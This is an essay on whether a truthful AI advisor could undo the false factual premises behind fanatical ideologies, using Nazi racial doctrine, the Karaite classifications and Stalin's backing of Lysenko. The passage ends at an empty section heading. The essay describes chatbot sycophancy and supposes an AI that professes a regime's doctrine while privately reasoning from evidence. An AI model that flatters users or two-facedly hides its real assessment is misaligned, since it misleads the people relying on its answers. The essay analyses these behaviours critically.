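# Truthful AI advisors and the false factual claims behind fanatical ideologies

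## The claim that facts could change a fanatical ruler

Ideological fanatics are absolutely certain of a political or religious doctrine, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to make the doctrine win. Nazism, Stalinism and the violent kinds of religious fundamentalism are the standard examples. These doctrines are partly moral, but they also make factual claims, such as that one race is biologically superior to another or that a few years of sacrifice will bring a perfect society. Many of those claims are false. Rulers can now consult an AI on almost any subject. If a ruler's cruelty follows from false beliefs, would an AI that corrects those beliefs end the cruelty?

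David Althaus and co-authors (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, chose the three traits in this definition because they appear in virtually all the relevant cases and are easy to remember. In their account, fanatics are certain because they follow an authority they believe cannot err, such as a holy book, a leader or a party, and they come to see doubt as a kind of treason. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, taught that its organization could not make mistakes. The division into "us" and "them" tends to spread until "them" includes people who accept most of the doctrine. Stalin had Trotskyists shot, for example, and ISIS killed Muslims for insufficient piety. Because fanatics expect victory to redeem the world, no amount of violence seems excessive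 to them as a means of achieving it.

According to one analysis, fanatical actors caused 174 million deaths in mass violence since 1800, about 69 percent of the total in the events it covered. The people who made this count say they are not historians and are unsure of many of their classifications. Even if the count is right, it shows who did the killing but not whether false beliefs made them do it, or whether they would have killed anyway and found other reasons.

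### The Nazi who could change his mind

The most dangerous form of fanaticism requires all three traits. Without hatred, a fanatic would have no motive for mass harm, and he would not act on that hatred unless he were also ready to use violence. To show what happens when certainty is missing, Althaus and co-authors describe in one sentence a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who holds the doctrine but remains open to changing his mind.

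The name "Bayesian Nazi" refers to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The rule multiplies the odds you previously gave a claim by how probable the new evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the Bayesian Nazi is 99 percent sure of the racial theory behind his politics, his odds are 99 to 1. A finding that is twenty times more probable if the theory is false lowers them to about 5 to 1, or 83 percent. A second, independent finding of the same strength lowers his confidence to about 20 percent, and a third to about 1 percent. If he starts at exactly 100 percent, these findings don't change his belief, because he gives the alternative a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by twenty still gives zero.

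A strict definition of fanaticism is a problem for the hope that an AI could persuade a fanatical ruler, because anyone whom evidence can move was never absolutely certain. But few real people are likely to be absolutely certain. Althaus and co-authors treat each trait as a matter of degree, and they describe fanatical movements as mixtures of true believers, people who conform under pressure, and cynical opportunists. So a ruler who sounds completely certain in speeches may be 95 percent certain in private, in which case evidence could still sway him. He may also be only 5 percent certain and find the doctrine useful, in which case the AI has no false belief to correct.

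### Which parts of a doctrine evidence can reach

A factual premise is a claim about the world that an ideology's followers use to justify their actions and that evidence could disprove. During the Black Death, crowds in several European towns killed Jews because they believed that Jews had poisoned the wells. Someone could have challenged this factual premise by pointing out that Jews were also dying of the plague and that it struck places where no Jews lived.

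A terminal preference is something a person wants for its own sake. A ruler has a terminal preference if he wants heretics to suffer because he thinks they deserve it, not because their suffering achieves anything. Learning that the punishments deter nobody would give him no reason to stop, because deterrence was not his goal.

In a reply to a reader of the essay, Althaus applied a similar distinction to wild animals, many of which live and die in pain. People who love nature generally do not want that pain. It is a by-product of something they value, and they might accept its removal if the forests and rivers stayed as they were. But somebody who thinks it morally good to make the wicked suffer wants the suffering itself, so he could not be satisfied without it.

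One rough test is to ask whether the person would still want the same thing if the premise turned out to be false. Outsiders can rarely run this test, and the person himself may not know the answer until he learns that the premise is false. Althaus and co-authors suggest that doctrines which justify cruelty may attract people who already have a taste for it. Such a person uses a false claim, such as the claim that an enemy poisoned a well, as a pretext, and refuting it mostly leads him to find another.

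Fanaticism does not need a false premise, either. In *What's so bad about fanaticism?* (2024), the philosopher Paul Katsafanas discusses John Brown, the American abolitionist. Brown and his sons killed five supporters of slavery with swords in 1856, and in 1859 he led a raid on a federal armory, hoping to start an uprising. He was certain, violent, and right that slavery was an abomination, so an advisor that told him the truth about slavery would only have confirmed him in his cause. Philosophers disagree about whether to call him a fanatic. Quassim Cassam reserves the word for people whose ideals are perverted. Katsafanas thinks fanaticism is bad because of the person's psychology, not the cause, so two people can pursue the same cause and only one of them be a fanatic. If Katsafanas is right, an advisor could correct every factual error in a doctrine without ending the fanaticism.

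### Honesty, truthfulness and sycophancy

People often ask for "honest" AI when they mean something more demanding. Honesty is saying what one believes. Truthfulness is saying what is so. Imagine that a regime builds a chatbot and trains it on nothing but the regime's own textbooks. Asked about the inferior race, the chatbot repeats the textbook. It conceals nothing, and in that sense it is honest, but what it says is false. (Whether an AI has beliefs at all is a matter of dispute. For present purposes its belief is the answer it would give if nobody's wishes were in play.)

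Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot may have the correct answer available and still give the welcome one. It may also say many true things when they please the user. It can give word-for-word the same reply as the textbook chatbot, but correcting it requires different incentives, whereas the textbook chatbot needs better evidence.

A ruler who wanted flattery from an AI would be reinforcing a tendency that ordinary users already encourage. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rate answers and then reinforcing the ones that score well. Althaus and co-authors, citing Sharma and colleagues (2023), note that raters tend to reward an AI for agreeing with them, and suspect that many people prefer vindication to honest feedback.

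A truthful AI advisor is an AI system that a ruler consults and that gives the answers the evidence supports, even when they are unwelcome. The definition is based on evidence because no advisor has direct access to the truth, and the best available evidence is sometimes misleading, though this hardly matters for claims like the poisoned wells.

### The hopeful argument in five links

The hope that such an advisor could end a ruler's cruelty is really a chain of five claims:

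1. The doctrine depends on a false factual premise.
2. The ruler consults the AI.
3. The AI tells the truth.
4. The ruler believes it.
5. The new belief changes what the ruler does.

The argument works only if every link holds. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones do. The whole chain then holds about a third of the time. If the chance that the ruler believes the AI is only 10 percent and the other four links stay at 80 percent, the figure falls to about 4 percent. One weak link can therefore make the conclusion unlikely even when the others are probable, and strong evidence for one link cannot establish the whole argument.

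A truthful AI advisor can fail to change a fanatical ruler in some ways that are easy to miss. The ruler can consult it every day about missiles and grain prices and never ask about the doctrine. He can also accept the correction and privately stop believing the doctrine, but carry on because other people still believe it and his officials, his army and his claim to rule all depend on it.

Each of the nine cases that follow tests one or more of these links. The histories of Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China are evidence of how far a doctrine depends on its factual claims, and of how rulers treated advisors and sciences that contradicted them. The experiments on conspiracy theories and on racial and antisemitic beliefs test whether people accept a correction and whether anything else about them changes. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and the chatbots that governments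 regulate show who decides what an AI may say. The two imagined rulers, a fanatic and a sadist, are the hardest tests of the links about belief and action.

### Would the ruler want to know?

Althaus and co-authors give reasons for and against this claim. On the hopeful side, they think that AI advisors could have enormous influence, and that truth-seeking ones could try to steer even fanatical users in more sensible directions. They are encouraged by experiments in which conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also think that dogma leads to bad decisions, which may do more harm as the world grows more complex. A regime that insists on an AI that agrees with it could lose ground to rivals whose AI follows the evidence, so even a fanatic might have a selfish reason to keep a truthful advisor.

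They acknowledge that competition pushes regimes toward accurate beliefs about rockets, but that it is much less clear whether it does the same for beliefs about heretics. Past regimes often thought clearly about weapons and dogmatically about everything else, a habit known as compartmentalization. An AI could learn this habit from the regime it serves, professing the doctrine in conversation while reasoning from evidence wherever power is at stake. The ruler would then get the benefits of a truthful system without ever hearing the truth about his doctrine.

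One reason for pessimism, Althaus and co-authors argue, is that a fanatic's deepest preference often appears to be for vindication of his existing beliefs, and that he may try to change reality when it conflicts with them. They quote a 2023 interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, imagines a believer building an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it". They also doubt that false beliefs come mainly from a lack of information. They cite an estimate that fake news makes up 0.15 percent of Americans' daily media diet, and they think people hold misguided beliefs more because they are motivated to than because somebody misled them. If so, better information would address only a minor cause. But the estimate covers Americans, who have a free press. It is weak evidence about a dictator, who may lack information because his subordinates are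 afraid to bring him bad news.

Katsafanas argues that some commitments are "dialectically invulnerable", meaning that no argument would dislodge them, because they never depended on how the argument came out. Someone with such a commitment can still consider objections and run thought experiments. Plenty of admirable people are committed in this way to a friend or a cause. According to Katsafanas, the fanatic differs because his sense of who he is depends on treating the value as sacred, and he takes other people's mere disagreement as a threat to it. A fanatical ruler may therefore see an AI that corrects him as another enemy, and may find a polite, well-sourced correction as threatening as a rude one.

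This is a strong reason to doubt that the ruler would believe the AI, but it is not conclusive, because the account is about values and not factual premises. A ruler could hold the survival of his nation sacred and still, in principle, learn that the minority he persecutes poses no danger to it. Whether he can depends on how closely the premise is tied to the value. If believing "they are our enemies" has become part of loyalty to the nation, he will see questioning the claim as betrayal and will not consider the evidence. If it is still only a belief about who is dangerous, an advisor has some chance of changing his mind.

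Whether a truthful advisor could change a ruler's mind also depends largely on who controls the AI. If the system was built abroad by developers who will not alter it for him, he can stop using it but cannot change its answers. A ruler who owns the system can believe it, ignore it, or have the developers retrain it until it gives different answers.

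## Nazi racial doctrine: which parts evidence could refute

Rudolf Hess reportedly called National Socialism "applied biology", and few political movements have claimed so much scientific support. Nazism is therefore a good test of the first step in the hopeful argument, that a fanatical doctrine depends on a false factual premise. But Nazi racial doctrine combined several claims, and evidence could weaken some of them far more than others.

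### Five claims in one doctrine

Nazi racial doctrine rested on the claim that humanity divides into biological races, each inheriting a fixed mental character along with its hair color and skull shape. This is a factual claim, and it is false. A Nazi who gave it up would have lost his reason for thinking that a Jew who converted to Christianity was still a Jew. He could still have hated Jews for their religion, as many Europeans had for centuries before race science.

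Nazi theorists ranked these races, with the "Nordic" race at the top. The ranking rested partly on a factual claim that archaeologists could show was wrong, that Nordic peoples had founded the great civilizations of antiquity. It also rested partly on a judgment about which abilities make one people better than another. Persecution hardly depended on the ranking, though. Nazi propaganda often showed Jews as cunning and powerful, so someone who stopped thinking of them as inferior could still fear them.

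The fear came from the claim that Jews were secretly working together to destroy Germany. The best-known evidence offered for it was the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery presented as the minutes of secret Jewish meetings. In 1921 Philip Graves, a journalist at *The Times* of London, showed that the forger had copied long passages from an 1864 French political satire that had nothing to do with Jews. The claim of a conspiracy was the easiest to check and probably the most dangerous, because it let people see mass murder as self-defense. Without it, people might still have despised Jews, but they would have felt much less urgency to act against them.

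Hitler also believed that races compete for land and food, and that a people that does not conquer will starve. In a book he dictated in 1928 but never published, he dismissed the idea that better farming or trade could feed Germany. After the war, West Germany became far richer than Nazi Germany had ever been, on little more than half of the prewar territory. An advisor in 1933 could not have cited that, but could have pointed to rising harvests and to crowded countries that lived well by trade. A ruler who accepted that evidence would have had less reason to invade his neighbors, though he might still have wanted their land for glory.

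The claim that one's own race ought to prevail is a value judgment, so it would survive even if evidence refuted the rest of the doctrine. But it justifies very little on its own. Someone who held it but had the facts right would not know which people counted as his race, and would have no reason to fear a Jewish conspiracy or to believe that Germany had to conquer land to avoid famine. Evidence could therefore have removed most of the case for genocide.

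### What scientists knew by 1935

Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, measured nearly 18,000 immigrants and their children between 1908 and 1910. One of his measurements was the cephalic index (the breadth of the head divided by its length, times 100), which many anthropologists treated as a stable mark of race. Boas found that children born in America to eastern European Jews had longer heads than those born in Europe, while the American-born children of Sicilians had rounder ones. Researchers who reanalyzed his data in 2002 and 2003 disagreed about how large the change was, but even a small change counted against a theory that used skulls as a fixed sign of race. In *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911), Boas also argued that individuals of the same race differ from each other more than the averages of different races do, and that nobody had traced a people's culture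 to its biology.

The biologist Julian Huxley and the anthropologist Alfred Haddon wrote *We Europeans* (1935) for general readers. They argued that every European nation is a mixture, that Jews are not a race in the biological sense, and that scientists should speak of "ethnic groups" instead of human "races". They also mocked the Nordic ideal by picturing a man as blond as Hitler and as tall as Goebbels.

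An honest advisor in 1935 would still have had to report that scientists disagreed. Respected researchers in Britain and the United States believed that races differed in inherited ability, and Huxley himself supported eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity through selective breeding. There was good evidence against fixed mental differences between races, but a ruler could easily have found a professor to contradict Boas.

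In Germany, professors who agreed with Boas were also in danger. Nazis burned Boas's book *Kultur und Rasse* in 1933. In 1935 the authorities took away the teaching license of Karl Saller, an anthropologist at Göttingen who held that races change and that the Germans were a mixture. Huxley and Haddon held a similar view, so any German colleague inclined to praise their book that year had seen that he might lose his license for it.

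### A racial law without a racial test

Racial science could not even identify the people the Nazis wanted to persecute. In the 1870s the German physician Rudolf Virchow organized a survey of the hair, eye and skin color of about 6.8 million schoolchildren. About 42 percent of the Jewish children were of the dark type, compared with 14 percent of the others, and 11 percent of the Jewish children were blond and blue-eyed. Only about 1.1 percent of all the children were Jewish, so an average group of a thousand would include about 5 Jewish children and 138 non-Jewish children of the dark type. Someone who guessed that a child of the dark type was Jewish would be wrong about 97 percent of the time.

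So the lawyers relied on religious records. The November 1935 regulation that implemented the Nuremberg racial laws defined a Jew as anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents. A person with two also counted if, for example, he belonged to a Jewish congregation or had a Jewish spouse. A grandparent counted as fully Jewish if he or she had belonged to the Jewish religious community, so officials could decide a case from parish and synagogue registers without a physical examination. Under this rule, a Christian woman with no Jewish ancestors who had converted to Judaism counted as a "racially" Jewish grandmother.

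Some Nazis recognized problems with defining Jewishness by race. According to Trevisan Semi (1990), in *The Jewish Journal of Sociology*, a government adviser named Baumgärtel admitted in July 1942 that there was no single criterion for such a definition. Mara Krueger, a Nazi novelist, argued in 1943 that the Nuremberg laws were about "the genealogy of religious adherence" and not about blood. Neither wanted the killing of Jews to stop because of this. They were arguing about the Karaites, a small group whom Baumgärtel wanted to spare and Krueger did not.

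### The Karaites: an opinion that affected who lived

The Karaites broke away from mainstream Judaism between the seventh and ninth centuries. They follow the Hebrew Bible but reject the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and commentary. *Nazi Germany and the Karaites in 1938–1944* (Feferman, 2011) describes them as a group of Jewish ancestry. By 1863 the Karaites of the Russian Empire had won the same rights as Christians. They increasingly presented themselves as a Turkic people, according to *How Jewish Scholars Helped Save Karaites from the Nazis* (Newman, 2016).

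Moshe Kovshanly, the leader of Germany's Karaites, counted only eleven of them, almost all in Berlin. They asked the German authorities to exempt them from the Nuremberg laws, and in December 1938 officials provisionally ruled that the Karaites were not a Jewish religious community. The laws classified people by their grandparents' religion, so this ruling was enough to take Karaites out of the definition of a Jew without any finding about their blood. Schur notes in *History of the Karaites* that the ruling fell short of recognizing a racial difference.

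After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the classification became a matter of life and death. The Einsatzgruppen, SS squads that followed the army, were shooting Jews town by town. Radchenko (2023), in *New Europe College Yearbook 2022-2023*, reports that in September the German administration in the Baltic region told its staff not to equate Karaites with Jews. In October one of the squads assembled more than a hundred Karaites in the Ukrainian town of Melitopol and asked what nation they belonged to. A local Karaite named Yalpachik and his friends wrote a short history of their people, and the head of the town council vouched for them. The squad released the Karaites but shot about 2,000 of the town's Jews that same week.

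The Krymchaks, another Crimean group, made a similar plea and failed. They spoke a Tatar dialect but followed rabbinic Judaism. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research center, recounts that SS researchers reported on them in early December 1941. The researchers stressed the Krymchaks' Jewish origin but also passed on their claim to be a branch of the Tatars, which left officials in Berlin free to decide either way. Within days Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered their extermination, at about the time he decided to spare the Karaites. In the town of Kerch, five Krymchak intellectuals gave the Germans an article meant to prove that their people were not Jews. The local command suspended its measures and asked officials in Berlin, who repeated the order. By the Krymchaks' own count, the Germans killed more than 5,500 of them, over 70 percent of the prewar population.

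Yad Vashem's *The Holocaust of the Mountain Jews* describes how the Germans murdered about 850 people in August and September 1942 in two Caucasus villages with large Mountain Jewish populations. In October, surviving Mountain Jews elsewhere, with help from their neighbors, persuaded the Germans to investigate whether the group was Jewish. The investigators thought the Mountain Jews did not look Jewish and noted that they practiced polygamy. By late December the SS had ruled that they were unrelated to Jews.

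Favorable rulings did not protect everyone. Schur credits the ruling on the Karaites with saving most of those in eastern Europe, but records that an SS squad murdered a group of them at Babi Yar, outside Kyiv, in September 1941. The following winter, after the order not to treat Karaites as Jews, Germans shot several dozen in Kharkiv, and they shot more in Krasnodar in 1942. Radchenko concludes that many squads applied the "final solution" on their own initiative to the Karaites they met.

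Historians also disagree about how far the expert opinions caused the decision to spare the Karaites. Trevisan Semi thinks that the Nazis did their best to reach the answer they wanted, because they needed the Crimean Tatars as allies and the Tatars regarded the Karaites as their own. Some experts were flexible. George Montandon, who advised the collaborationist government in France, published two articles in the same issue of a journal in January 1943, one counting the Karaites as part of the Jewish ethnic group and the other concluding that they were not Jews. Feferman gives racial theory a major role, and finds that officials became more willing to depart from it as the war turned against Germany. The timing of the original ruling supports him, since Germany was not at war in 1938 and needed nothing from the Tatars. Ties to the Tatars also did not save the Krymchaks, who had married Tatars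 and spoke their language. So the classification probably did matter, even if politics was part of why the Nazis kept it.

The case of the Karaites is the best evidence from Nazi Germany that a factual opinion can change whom a regime kills, but it is awkward evidence for the value of a truthful advisor because the opinion was probably wrong. During the war the Nazis ordered Jewish scholars in the ghettos to report on the Karaites' origins. Meir Balaban, in Warsaw, had argued for most of his life that the Karaites were a branch of the Jewish people, but he told the Nazis the opposite. In Vilna, Zelig Kalmanovitch debated the question with the Karaite leader Seraya Szapszał in front of the Germans and deliberately supported Szapszał's case. The historian Philip Friedman asked to be excused, and later explained that an objective study showing a probable Jewish origin for the Karaites "might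 endanger their lives". Friedman was the only one of the scholars approached by the Nazis who survived the Holocaust.

These opinions came too late to have caused the 1938 ruling, but they may have kept officials from reversing it. An AI that said what the evidence supported would have given the answer that Friedman was afraid to give. It could have added that no biological fact makes anyone a Jew, but the Krymchaks' fate suggests how Himmler might have used a report that left the question open. Sparing the Karaites also did not help other Jews. Radchenko writes that in 1941 Karaite representatives in Kyiv helped the Germans identify "pseudo-Karaites", people who had claimed to be Karaites to survive.

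### How believers absorb a refutation

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos described scientific research programs as having a hard core, which supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of extra assumptions that connect the core to what people can observe. Predictions follow only from the core and the belt together, so a failed prediction shows that something in the combination is false but not which part. Supporters can therefore blame the belt.

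Blaming a supporting belief instead of the core one can be quite reasonable. Suppose an anthropologist is 95 percent sure of his core belief, that races have fixed inherited characters, and 60 percent sure that head shape is a reliable sign of race. Suppose too that the two beliefs are independent. If both are true, the head shapes of immigrants' children should not change. If either is false, assume there is an even chance that they will. Boas then reports that they do change. By Bayes' rule, the anthropologist's confidence in head shape as a sign of race should drop from 60 percent to 7 percent, but his confidence in fixed races only from 95 percent to 88 percent.

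Each time he adopts a new sign of race that he trusts at 60 percent, and it fails in the same way, his odds on the core belief that races have fixed characters should fall to 40 percent of what they were. After four failures, he should be only about 33 percent confident in that belief. But he can stay convinced indefinitely if he treats each failure as a separate small problem and never considers their combined effect.

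Lakatos judged a research program by whether its repairs led to successful new predictions, and the repairs to racial theory did not. Hans Günther, the regime's favorite racial theorist, conceded that the Jews were a mixture of races but kept describing them as a biological danger. Waldemar Holtz, the lawyer who ran the Karaite inquiry, relied on "racial psychology". He reasoned that Karaites were probably not Jews because they had a military tradition and worked the land, so he was using an antisemitic stereotype in place of a biological test. In remarks from February 1945 attributed to Hitler, which some historians consider a forgery, he concedes that there is no Jewish race in the genetic sense and calls the Jews a race of the mind.

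The conspiracy claim survived refutation more crudely. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that the best proof the *Protocols* were genuine was that a newspaper kept complaining they were a forgery. Joseph Goebbels, later his propaganda minister, wrote in his diary in 1924 that he thought they were a forgery but believed in their "inner" truth. An advisor with better evidence of the forgery would not have changed either man's mind.

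### Was the science only a pretext?

A skeptic could say that this takes the science too seriously, because Hitler hated Jews and would have found other reasons to persecute them even if biologists had refuted every racial claim in 1933. Goebbels's diary fits this view, and so does the ease with which lawyers replaced biology with synagogue registers to determine who was Jewish.

The time Nazi officials spent on the Karaites suggests that racial science was more than a pretext. Officials were still arguing about the group in July 1944, as the Red Army advanced. They decided that the Karaites were not Jews, but still forbade them to marry Germans because they classed them as a foreign race. Racial theory may not have created the Nazis' hatred of Jews, but it changed whom they killed. Earlier persecutors had often spared Jews who accepted baptism, whereas the Nazis murdered Christians because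 of their Jewish grandparents.

If false premises caused the hatred, a ruler who came to trust an honest advisor should lose interest in persecution as he learned the facts, and correcting the conspiracy claim would do the most good. If the hatred came first, he would drop the refuted claim, adopt another, and perhaps get rid of the advisor. Hitler's and Goebbels's responses to the *Protocols* suggest that their hatred came first. Some of the doctors, lawyers and officials who served them may have believed in racial science more sincerely, and an honest advisor might have had more success with these subordinates than with the ruler.

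A fanatical ruler is most likely to listen when the advisor's answer doesn't challenge the doctrine and only identifies whom it applies to. An AI that truthfully told him which villages were Jewish would influence him, and the villagers would die as a result.

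## Stalin and Lysenko: a ruler who accepted some sciences and not others

Stalin banned genetics in 1948 and tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The bomb depended on modern physics, which Marxist philosophers had attacked for years, while genetics could have helped him feed a hungry country. Experts in both fields could have told him what the evidence supported, and several geneticists tried.

### What Lysenko promised

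Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, became famous around 1930 for vernalization, which means chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers can sow them in spring. Botanists had known since the nineteenth century that this treatment can make plants ripen sooner. Lysenko also claimed that it would greatly increase harvests and that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring. The second claim is a form of Lamarckism, the theory that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life. Geneticists already knew that plants don't inherit the effects of vernalization, and Lysenko went on to deny that genes exist.

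In 1929, four plant scientists advised the government to test vernalization, a seed treatment, thoroughly before introducing it widely, but the authorities ordered farms to adopt it in 1931 (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). Stalin had forced peasants into collective farms, agriculture was in crisis, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–1933. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed new crop varieties, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. By 1935 vernalization had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed these problems on enemies, and that explanation appealed to Stalin.

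Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had collected seeds in about fifty countries, hoping to end hunger. When the commissar for agriculture asked him to help Lysenko, he did so in good faith. He lost the presidency of the Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1935, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. Lysenko also had the help of Isaak Prezent, a Marxist ideologist. According to Rispoli, that help was crucial in turning Lysenko from a plant breeder into a political force. In 1939 the two men complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was spreading the impression that the Soviet Union persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

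### What Stalin had been told

Stalin heard the case against Lysenko. *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work* (Kojevnikov, 1998) describes how the geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who worked in the party's propaganda department after the war, wrote to the Central Committee that Lysenko's monopoly was damaging the reputation of Soviet science abroad. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young chemist who headed the party's science section, told a meeting of propagandists that Lysenko had done direct damage by suppressing other approaches. Zhdanov was about as well placed as a critic could be, since his father was the second most powerful man in the party and Stalin liked Yuri and wanted him as a son-in-law.

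Lysenko complained to Stalin, who raised the matter with the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. *Stalin och Lysenko*, by the biologist Medvedev (2003), draws on the memoirs of Dmitri Shepilov, a propaganda official who says he criticized Lysenko at the meeting and defended Zhdanov. Stalin replied that they had to support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists", meaning Soviet followers of the American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan. According to a minister's diary, Stalin admitted on May 31 that Lysenko had made mistakes as a scientist and needed supervision, but thought that anyone who tried to destroy him was helping people like Zhebrak.

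Lysenko wrote to Stalin in October 1947 that Western genetics served eugenics and racism. The accusation was partly true, since some geneticists had promoted eugenics, but it had no bearing on whether genes exist. Stalin replied within four days that Ivan Michurin's theory was the only scientific one in biology. Michurin was a fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his own ideas.

Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that Lysenko was bound to win. Kojevnikov thinks the outcome depended more on how skillfully each side used the party's rules for debate, and Lysenko used them well by appealing to Zhdanov's superiors. The letter Stalin wrote almost six months before Zhdanov's lecture supports the first view, at least as far as Stalin's own opinions go.

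### "And mathematics? And Darwin?"

Late on July 27, 1948, Lysenko came to the Kremlin to discuss the speech he was about to give to the Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Stalin had edited all 49 pages by hand, and he spent about an hour explaining his changes. The historians Vladimir Esakov and Kirill Rossianov found the marked-up draft in the party archive in the early 1990s, and Rossianov analyzed it in *Editing Nature* (1993).

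Stalin's edits removed some of the Marxism from Lysenko's speech without making it more accurate. As Medvedev recounts, Stalin cut a whole section on the false foundations of "bourgeois" biology and changed "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics". Where Lysenko had written that all science is based on class, Stalin wrote in the margin, "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He also added a passage saying that the Lamarckians had been closer to the truth than their opponents. Stalin had expressed Lamarckian views as early as 1906, in his essay *Anarchism or Socialism?*, when Lysenko was a child.

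About 700 people attended the session, which began on July 31. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report, and in the transcript, *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), the whole audience stands to applaud. According to Medvedev, the committee had done neither. Stalin had told Lysenko to say it had. Three of the eight defenders recanted immediately, and only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport never did. That autumn universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, and officials had textbooks and laboratory strains destroyed.

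Stalin heard the geneticists' advice but did not believe it. It contradicted an opinion he had held for about forty years, and it came from people with foreign colleagues at the start of the Cold War. Lysenko's offer was also more attractive. In 1946 Stalin had given Lysenko 200 grams of branching wheat seed, from which Lysenko promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare. Ordinary wheat fields yielded 700 or 800, and 2,000 in an exceptionally good year. An honest advisor would have had to tell Stalin that no one could keep this promise, while a sycophantic one could have agreed with Lysenko and been safe for several harvests.

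### The physics conference that never met

Soviet philosophers had long accused relativity and quantum mechanics of "idealism", the view that reality depends on the mind. After Lysenko's victory, physicists at Moscow University saw a chance to attack their rivals in the Academy of Sciences. A committee met about forty times over three months to prepare a national conference for March 21, 1949. Its draft resolution accused Lev Landau, who later won a Nobel Prize, of servility toward the West and Yakov Frenkel of spreading idealism. But the conference did not open as planned, and in April the party's Secretariat postponed it indefinitely.

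According to a story physicists tell, Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the bomb project, suggested to its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, a purge of relativity and quantum mechanics. Kurchatov answered that the bomb was based on both theories. Beria told Stalin, who therefore cancelled the conference. One version comes from a mailing-list post by Kowalski, who quoted the physicist Eduard Kruglyakov, who had heard it from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin.

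Historians have found no document that confirms this conversation. The official who proposed the delay wrote only that the organizers had prepared the meeting badly, and nothing in the archives shows that Beria or Stalin took part in the decision. Kurchatov also had less influence that spring than the story implies, because he had not yet shown that his bomb would work. Kojevnikov regards the quarrel between the university and the academy as the main cause of the affair. The draft resolution did not call for banning any theory, so the conference would probably have ruined careers but left quantum mechanics alone.

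Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists did use the bomb to protect themselves and saved their field from the fate of biology. Borinskaya and colleagues agree that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented the conference. During the preparations, the accusers did not criticize anyone who was working on the bomb, which supports this view. The bomb probably did protect physics, even if Kurchatov never had that conversation with Beria.

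### Why the bomb and not the wheat?

Stalin's treatment of physics is a good example of compartmentalization, the habit of following evidence only where it brings power. His treatment of biology fits less well, because he badly wanted better wheat, which would also have made his state stronger.

The two fields differ more clearly in how hard it is to hide a failure. Everyone at a bomb test can tell whether the bomb exploded. After a bad harvest, Lysenko could blame drought, careless farm managers or sabotage, and promise something new for the following year. Officials who were afraid to report failures made this easier.

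Stalin's personal convictions also mattered. In 1950 he intervened in linguistics against the followers of Nikolai Marr, whose revolutionary and anti-Western theory of language had official support. Stalin backed the comparative method that linguists used elsewhere, although it had no military use. He evidently could accept mainstream science over a more "Soviet" alternative when he had no old belief to defend. A ruler's doctrine is therefore a poor guide to which facts he will reject, and an advisor would also need to know what the ruler has believed since he was young.

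### Do false beliefs become too expensive?

The hope that fanatics will lose to truth-seeking rivals depends on how much their errors weaken them. Lysenko's career shows that rulers can stay in power for decades despite serious harm from such errors. *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again* (Pollock, 2009) describes harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years. But Stalin died in 1953, and Lysenko won over his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of huge harvests. The party fully rejected Lysenko's plans only after it removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Meanwhile, American farmers had more than doubled their corn yields since the 1930s, with the help of fertilizer and of hybrid seed that geneticists had developed. In 1963 the Soviet Union had to buy millions of tons of foreign wheat, though drought and bad planning were also to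 blame. During the same years, the country built a hydrogen bomb and launched the first satellite.

A rough calculation shows why a regime can survive this. Suppose that farming makes up a fifth of the economy and a false theory of heredity reduces harvests by a tenth. The country loses 2 percent of its output. Many people may go hungry, but the loss doesn't threaten the ruler. Now suppose that dogma affects every industry, so that the economy grows by 2 percent a year instead of 3. After fifty years it will be 39 percent smaller than it would have been, and a rival could exploit that. False beliefs seriously weaken a country against its rivals only if they spread across fields, which compartmentalization prevents.

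Some Soviet breeders limited the damage even within agriculture, so the regime got better wheat without giving up its doctrine. Pavel Luk'ianenko used genetic methods to develop a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the 1948 session he said his work was based on Michurin's biology. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that leading breeders kept relying on Vavilov's work while pretending to use Lysenko's methods.

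Luk'ianenko is a human precedent for the two-faced AI that Althaus and co-authors worry about, but he could keep up the pretense for only one crop, at some risk to himself. An AI trained to state doctrine could do so in every field, and dogma might then handicap a regime less as technology advanced. Fanatics could also stay in power without overtaking their rivals. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* includes the possibility that no side ever wins and that fanatics permanently control part of the world, or of space.

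### "Jewish physics" and the German bomb

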